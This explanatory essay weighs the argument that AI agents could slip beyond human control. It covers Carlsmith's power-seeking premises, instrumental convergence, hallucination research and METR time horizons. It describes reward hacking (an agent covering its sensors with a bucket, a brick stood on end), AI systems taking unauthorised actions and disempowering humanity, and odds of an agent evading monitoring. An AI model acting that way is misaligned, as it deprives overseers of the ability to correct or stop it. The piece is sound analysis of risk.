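# From unreliable chatbots to AI systems that people struggle to control: the capability steps and the evidence for each

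## The argument and its steps

Whether people could lose control of artificial intelligence is one of the central disputes in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Losing control means that nobody can reliably stop or correct an AI system any more. The dispute is mostly about language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which the public knows at least as well for making things up as for anything alarming. It takes a long argument to get from a chatbot that invents a court ruling to a system that nobody can switch off, and almost every claim in that argument could turn out to be false.

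### Models, agents and training

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one fragment of a word at a time. Developers train it by having it guess the next fragment across an enormous body of writing, and after each round they adjust billions of internal numbers to make the guesses a little better. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, which is one reason models hallucinate, meaning that they present plausible but false statements as fact.

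Further training turns the text predictor into something that follows instructions and solves problems. In much of this training, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored better. Scoring is easiest on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result quickly, for example by running tests on a piece of software. A business plan is much harder to score, and it may take years to find out whether it was good. A model can therefore become excellent at verifiable tasks without anyone knowing how far the skill carries over to other work.

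Scores can also reward the wrong behavior. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells the case of an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release. It learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall.

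On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page, and software executes it and returns the result. The loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The surrounding software, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and usually some of the limits on the agent. The same model can do far more in one harness than in another, so a test of an agent measures the model and harness together.

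### Nine steps

The argument from here to loss of control goes roughly like this:

1. Errors become rare, or people and software catch them before they matter.
2. Agents finish long tasks, of the kind that take a skilled person days or weeks.
3. Success on test tasks carries over to real work, where goals are vague and information is missing.
4. Progress continues as developers put in more computing power.
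5. AI systems do research with little human direction, including research on AI.
6. AI development speeds up.
7. The speed-up feeds itself, because better AI does better AI research (recursive self-improvement).
8. Some systems take unauthorised actions, outside the limits their operators set.
9. People cannot reliably stop or correct those systems.

Most of these steps are claims that AI systems can, or soon will, do something they could not do before. The step about unauthorised action concerns what systems *tend* to do, which evidence about ability cannot settle. For example, most accountants who understand a payment system well enough to empty the company's account don't do it. Ability still matters, because a slight tendency to ignore instructions is a nuisance in a weak agent and could be a disaster in a strong one. But an experiment that measures ability does not necessarily measure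 tendency, or vice versa.

The usual link between the two is what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable agents with all sorts of goals will seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad thinks that showing power would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents that would go as far as disempowering humanity, and an agent that pursues power might stop well short of that. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments, informal and mathematical, fail to establish a claim this strong.

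The distinction seems right, but his reassurance about present models is less convincing. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weak evidence about what an agent does many hours into a task, after reinforcement learning that rewarded results. His main conclusion is also only that certain arguments for the step fail, so the step could still be true.

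### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is probably the most carefully laid out version of the argument. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They base those plans on models of the world that represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining power over people. He asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to humanity.

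Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the probabilities together. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, later asked its superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to estimate probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) published their figures next to his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

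| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith's estimate | His running product | Superforecasters' median | Their running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
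| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

So about 5%, on Carlsmith's original numbers. In May 2022 he added a note that raised the total to above 10%.

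The superforecasters are more inclined than Carlsmith to think that people will build these systems and have trouble making them safe, but less inclined to think that the trouble will then grow. Carlsmith considers a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) very different from the end of human control, and he expects smaller accidents to prompt some response beforehand. He doubts that the response will be good enough, given the number of developers, their varying levels of caution, and the poor record of international coordination.

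Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reached a much higher estimate than Carlsmith. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for longer than most. He took a three-premise version of the argument from the appendix of Carlsmith's report and replaced Carlsmith's figures of 65%, 35% and 20% with 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. All of these numbers are judgments rather than measurements, as Carlsmith acknowledges. His own low-end and high-end inputs give results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The premises are still useful because they show where people disagree.

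### Steps the argument can do without

Nearly all of the capability steps in the nine-step list fall under Carlsmith's first premise, which he supports with his own forecast of AI progress and does not argue for in the report. Recursive self-improvement plays little part, and Carlsmith says he puts less weight on it, and on very sudden jumps in ability, than some other writers do. A system could meet his definition through hacking, strategy and persuasion while human researchers went on developing AI at the ordinary pace. People could therefore lose control even if AI systems never did research, development never sped up, and no feedback arose between the two. They would have more time in that case to notice a problem and respond, which ought to make the last step less likely.

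Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, similarly says that the core case of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not depend on how fast progress goes at the end. In that book, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Harms also mentions routes that don't require unauthorised action. Someone could use an obedient system to build a weapon, or people could keep handing over decisions to avoid being outcompeted, until they have little left to decide. Each step can be dropped in some version of the argument except the last, which is the conclusion.

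Philosophers have also stated the argument as a deduction, without probabilities. Suppose that by 2100 people can build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity. Commercial and military incentives are strong and there will be many possible builders, so somebody builds it. Nobody has a dependable method for giving an AI the goals its designers intend, so at least one such system ends up with the wrong goals. Disempowering humanity would serve most wrong goals, so that system tries to do it, and it succeeds.

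That last inference is true almost by definition, because "capable" here means "would succeed if it tried". The difficulty now lies in the earlier premise that "people are able to build it", which includes the claim that the system would overcome any resistance from governments, companies and other AI systems. Thorstad also rejects the step from "would serve its goals" to "tries". Defenders reply that a system optimising for a fixed goal will use any means that advances that goal on balance, and that human scruples will affect its choices only if training instilled them. Much then depends on whether trained AI systems are single-minded optimisers or have messier motives, more like people's, which nobody yet knows.

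### How uncertain steps combine

The chance that several steps all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second *given the first*, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. If the steps are independent, the chance of each is the same whether or not the others happen. Four independent steps at 50% each have a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, chance of all happening.

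Now suppose all four steps depend on whether today's training methods produce real, general competence or something that only looks like it on tests. Suppose also that these two possibilities are equally likely, and that each step has a 90% chance if the competence is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all four is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, which is about 33%, more than five times the earlier answer.

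Each success is evidence that this is the favourable world. If the first step comes true, the probability of being in that world rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. The third and fourth steps have probabilities of 89% and 90%, provided the steps before them also come true. Someone who assigns 50% to all four steps ignores the evidence from the earlier successes.

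Dependence can also work in the other direction. If an agent takes an alarming unauthorised action and its operators respond by tightening their controls, the action has made loss of control less likely.

The 33% is also odd because it is the average of 66% and 0.01%, which puts it far from the risk in either world. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Alex Bates, argues that an average misleads when the chance of each step could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but Bates prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This leaves room for a minority of worlds where the risk is much higher, and those are presumably the ones to worry about when deciding on precautions.

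### Too many steps, or one bad one

Yudkowsky calls the error in such calculations the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016) quotes his three complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. First, people don't revise their views enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they are reluctant to give any stage a very high or very low probability, so a writer can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. Soares makes the third complaint against Carlsmith, noting that a 50% probability for each question gives 12.5% after three questions and about 1.5% after six, whatever the questions are.

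In a recent exchange, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and put the chance of catastrophe at 2.6% by combining five estimates. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, ordinary training has a 70% chance of making them safe. If it doesn't, better methods have a 70% chance of succeeding. If those fail too, people have a 60% chance of shutting things down after a near miss, and if they don't, there is a 20% chance that the AI couldn't win anyway. Harms replies that it is easier to say an estimate takes the earlier stages into account than to make it do so. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than the blogger expected, so the better methods should also look less likely to work. Lowering their chance from 70% to 40% doubles the total to about 5%.

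Kaufman and Carlsmith defend the method. Yudkowsky used Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a bad example, but Kaufman had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones. He also points out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the fractions of customers who pass each stage. Carlsmith replies to Soares that "AI arrives", "making it safe is hard" and "we fail and all die" are separate claims, and that a reasonable person can doubt each one separately. Combining them into one question leaves those doubts in place but makes them easier to forget. Splitting can also inflate a danger. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds modest. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction.

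The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but Carlsmith reports that they put the overall chance at 1% when they estimated it directly. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but it is only suggestive, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products even if each member's estimates are consistent.

A deeper disagreement is about whether catastrophe requires every step in the argument. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which all six conditions must hold, with one Soares makes elsewhere, in which any one of several conditions would be enough. If three independent routes to disaster each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 49%. Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could happen without all his premises and treats the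 product of their probabilities as a lower bound on the risk, though he would be much less worried if one of them turned out to be false.

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that the argument is only as strong as its weakest step. They are right if every step is necessary, because the conclusion can't be more probable than its least probable step. If the superforecasters are right to put 5% on trouble growing into full disempowerment, the probability of the conclusion is at most 5%, even if all the other premises are certain. So extensive evidence that agents finish longer and longer tasks can't make up for a lack of evidence that people would be unable to stop them.

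The step with the least evidence may not be the least likely. Nobody has watched humanity try and fail to correct a powerful AI system, which justifies wide uncertainty about the last step but not a low probability. Evidence about the early steps helps in estimating that probability only where the steps have a common cause. For example, an agent that can work unsupervised for a week probably also has more of the skills it would need to get around a safeguard. But how quickly its operators would notice, and whether they would be willing to switch off a system their business relies on, depend on the operators.

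## Hallucination, and whether small errors rule out long tasks

The nine-step argument begins with the claim that errors become rare, or that people and software catch them before they matter. Many sceptics reject this first step. They point out that language models still make things up, and that an agent that takes hundreds of actions will eventually act on something it made up. How damaging this is depends on why models hallucinate and on how one mistake affects a long task.

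### Facts that the training text doesn't settle

In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and none was in autumn, when his birthday falls.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes answers like these to both stages of training. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, produces errors about facts that the text doesn't settle. Later training and testing favour models that guess over those that admit they don't know.

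The argument about pretraining compares writing with an easier job, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Its verdict counts as "valid" if that probability is above a cut-off, namely 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Then:

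*rate of falsehoods ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − miscalibration*

Miscalibration here is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. If the model accepts some falsehoods, each has a probability above the cut-off, so when the model writes freely it produces them at least as often as they come up among the test's false statements. If the model rejects some true statements and is well calibrated, it puts as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does. Little of that probability can belong to true statements, because there are few of them and none has a probability above the cut-off, so the rest belongs to falsehoods. Both kinds of mistake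 therefore correspond to falsehoods in the model's writing. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

Pretraining tends to remove miscalibration, because a model that puts too much or too little probability above the cut-off could improve its predictions by rescaling. The middle term is also tiny for birthdays, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the main remaining term is the difficulty of the test. Models learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, and they rarely make spelling mistakes. But there is no pattern to learn for a stranger's birthday, so a model that has never read the date can only guess.

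Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how much a model has never read. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound is lower by a correction for sample size, about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with a hundred million. A better learning algorithm doesn't help unless it gives up calibration.

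Some hallucinations have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. The correct answer is one, and the question contains all the information needed to work it out. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

The theorem shows only that a model can't be both calibrated to its training text and free of errors. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, as many writers have argued it is. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it imitates human writing terribly. Later training can likewise make a model a worse imitator in order to avoid errors.

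An earlier version of this theory, published by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, treats anything that can appear in the source documents as a "fact". *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is a correct new discovery. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting any set of statements count as errors.

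### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

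They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining to answer score 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 at 90%. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer under the 50% rule, where its expected score is 0.2, but decline under the 75% rule, where it is −0.6.

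OpenAI's web article on this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows how much the choice of score matters. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy alone. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A program that declined every question would score higher than both, with 0.

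The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish that grading is why hallucinations persist. That depends on how much developers let benchmark scores shape their models, and Kalai and colleagues support the claim with a survey of benchmarks rather than a training experiment. OpenAI's comparison is slight evidence against it. The company cut wrong answers by almost two thirds while the popular benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer, so the incentive can't be overwhelming.

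### Hallucination rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests each model on 6,000 expert-level questions in subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't search and are instructed to answer only if confident. The benchmark uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

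The hallucination rate on this benchmark is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined or got partly right. A rate of 80% means that the model gave a wrong answer to four in five of those questions, not that 80% of all its answers were false.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a best net score of 13 on the original questions in late 2025. The best score rose to 33 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking of April 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table draws on the 2025 paper, the April ranking and the revised *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures those sources don't give are calculated from their formulas,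 with some rounding.

| Model and question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5, original (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised (autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised (autumn 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

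GPT-5.5 had a worse hallucination rate than GPT-5 but still gave fewer wrong answers, because it got more questions right. Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it is far more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, Carbon would still score above zero and Fable 5.1 would score about −130, though Fable 5.1 would presumably decline more often if the instructions said to answer only when at least 90% confident.

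The lowest rate on the revised questions is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score is outside the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right and declined most of the others. This is decent evidence that developers can train most of the guessing out of a model, though it then leaves many questions unanswered. Even a weak model can have a low rate. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that could only have achieved it by almost never giving a wrong answer.

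### The arithmetic of compounding errors

In a March 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one piece at a time, each depending on those before it.) He argued that small errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, steps fail independently, and no errors are corrected, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time.

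*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task an agent can complete at a given accuracy per step. At 99.9% per step, the agent gets through 100 steps 90% of the time. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is about 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look like stagnation on a benchmark of short questions, therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Halving a small error rate doubles the length.

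Fixing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. Suppose an agent still makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, but it or some software catches nine in ten of those mistakes and fixes them before they do damage. Unrepaired mistakes then affect only 0.1% of steps, and the agent has a 50% chance of getting through 693 steps instead of 69. People do long projects this way too, since few of them get 99.9% of their steps right the first time.

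Checking only works if the checker notices the mistake and someone can undo it. A programmer's tests will often expose a faulty line of code within seconds, but an agent can't unsend an email or restore a database that nobody backed up. A model that checks its own work may also still hold the false belief that caused the mistake, so checking again would help little. The formula is sound, but it doesn't show whether real agents meet its assumptions.

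### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, tested something close to the simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He used data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had run agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and recorded how long each task takes a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person explained the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under this model, an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is its half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

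The model also predicts the horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. If the model is right, failing any part of a task usually means failing the whole task, so agents aren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

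*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts models' 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons, somewhat shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. A failure rate that starts high and then falls would fit better. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve to METR's data with a parameter for how the failure rate changes during a task. A value of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, so people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later.

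In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepts that agents probably don't have the constant failure rate his earlier model assumed. They do better on very long tasks than that model predicted, and worse on short ones. At Hamilton's value of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about half a minute, against nearly nine minutes on the constant-rate model. METR's type of curve fits the data about equally well and gives 99% horizons some twenty times as long as Hamilton's. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

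The failure rate may only appear to fall during a task. Suppose an agent's half-life is ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half, and never changes during a task. The agent will complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If the same constant failure rate applied to every task, an agent that completed 47% of one-hour tasks would complete only 22% of two-hour tasks. The rate seems to fall because the long tasks the agent completes are nearly all from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a curve like METR's can come from such a mixture whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

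Zhao looked instead at repeated runs of the same task. If failures were random slips, an agent would often succeed on one run and fail on the next. In METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent, a comparison Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian. This suggests that agents often fail because particular tasks are beyond them, rather than because of bad luck. Zhao calculates from METR's older dataset that the failure rate of five leading models was neither constant nor falling on average, but this depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times.

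### Adding numbers for a very long time

Zhao thinks settling the matter takes experiments that test the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues had run some in 2025. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

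Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors was below 50% by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

The researchers then changed the record of earlier answers that the model could see. With a flawless record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Both large and small models made more new errors as the researchers added more errors to the record. A likely explanation is that these models learned to continue text in the same pattern, so after many wrong sums they tend to produce another. For such models *p*ⁿ is too high an estimate, because *p* itself falls after a mistake.

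By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was entirely wrong as when it was correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Removing their earlier reasoning from the context may also help, since deleting earlier turns helped the non-reasoning models too. Telling the non-reasoning models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

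Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, its result would imply about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

A spreadsheet does this job perfectly, and a real agent would use one. The experiments also gave no credit for correcting a mistake, used models from 2025, and involved none of the choices that make real tasks hard. Sinha and colleagues do report that earlier errors also lead to further ones in more realistic agent tests, including simulated online shopping. Their results are good evidence that how much errors compound depends on the model and can change with training, but weaker evidence about how long a current agent can work.

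### What fewer hallucinations would show about agents

When GPT-5 failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining to answer, yet it was also by far the best model at long addition. Recalling an obscure fact and carrying out a thousand simple steps are different skills. A model that often answers wrongly when it should decline can still finish long tasks, especially if it can look things up. So persistent hallucination is not a good reason to think that models can't do them.

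Falling hallucination rates would still suggest that models are getting better at judging what they know. An agent with that skill can search, run a test or ask its operator before it acts on a guess. This matters most where the environment gives no quick feedback. An agent that invents a software function can try again when the program crashes, but an invented court ruling goes unnoticed until a lawyer checks it, perhaps after the brief has reached the judge.

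But a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining more questions, and an agent that stops at every uncertain step won't finish much. An agent that knows its own limits may still be unable to plan or to work in a messy setting. METR's researchers read transcripts of agents' runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones repeated actions that had failed. The agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. Researchers should therefore measure directly whether agents finish long tasks.

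Hallucination rates also don't measure whether an agent stays within its operators' limits. Errors would compound most severely for an agent that ignored those limits, because an operator who notices one suspicious action can end the attempt before the agent can repair the slip. If monitoring gives each of 100 steps an independent 1% chance of exposing the agent, it gets through unnoticed 37% of the time.

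## How long a task agents can finish: METR's time horizons

METR directly measures how long a task agents can finish, and its time horizons are probably the best-known evidence that they can finish long ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits METR's chart of growing horizons with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development. The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger anyone. To judge between these views, it helps to know how METR turns a collection of programming tasks into a single number.

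### From tasks to a number

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Each of the 170 tasks comes with a program that scores the result. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less. One of these is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

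METR then timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, on the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average (for one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5). For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

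Each model attempted each task about eight times. For tasks that gave partial credit, METR counted an attempt as a success if its score reached a threshold based on human performance.

Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so doubling a task's length changes the odds of success by the same factor whether it goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

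Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to fit the curves, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. METR ignores how long the agent takes, which may be ten minutes or all night. The number applies only to tasks like the ones in METR's collection, so it doesn't mean that the agent can do half of everything a person does in two hours.

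### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the original tasks, METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve relating task length to the chance of success. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, so each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A 95% chance of success, or odds of 19 to 1, requires a little over seven halvings from 289 minutes, which gives a task length of about two minutes.

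The table compares this curve with the constant failure rate that Ord proposed. All the figures below the first row are calculated, except the 27-minute figure.

| Chance of success | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

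So Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. But for tasks of nearly ten hours, twice its 50% horizon, METR's curve predicts a 40% chance of success, while a constant failure rate would predict 25%.

The two-minute figure is a fragile extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues say they don't have enough data to measure 95% horizons with confidence. Opus 4.5's curve is also unusually shallow. Its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a sixth to a quarter for the models in the 2025 paper. With a slope like theirs, the same 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply a 95% horizon of 6 to 15 minutes. Part of the difference may be noise, since Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with one slope for all models predict new results better than curves with a separate slope for each.

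When they let the data determine how hard tasks of each length are for AI, they found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A small change in success rate can therefore move an 80% horizon from one end of this range to the other. It also means that raising the 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 therefore required little improvement in the models. This doesn't apply to the growth since then, because the leading models had already passed this range.

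### From two seconds to sixteen hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The later figures here come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
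| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

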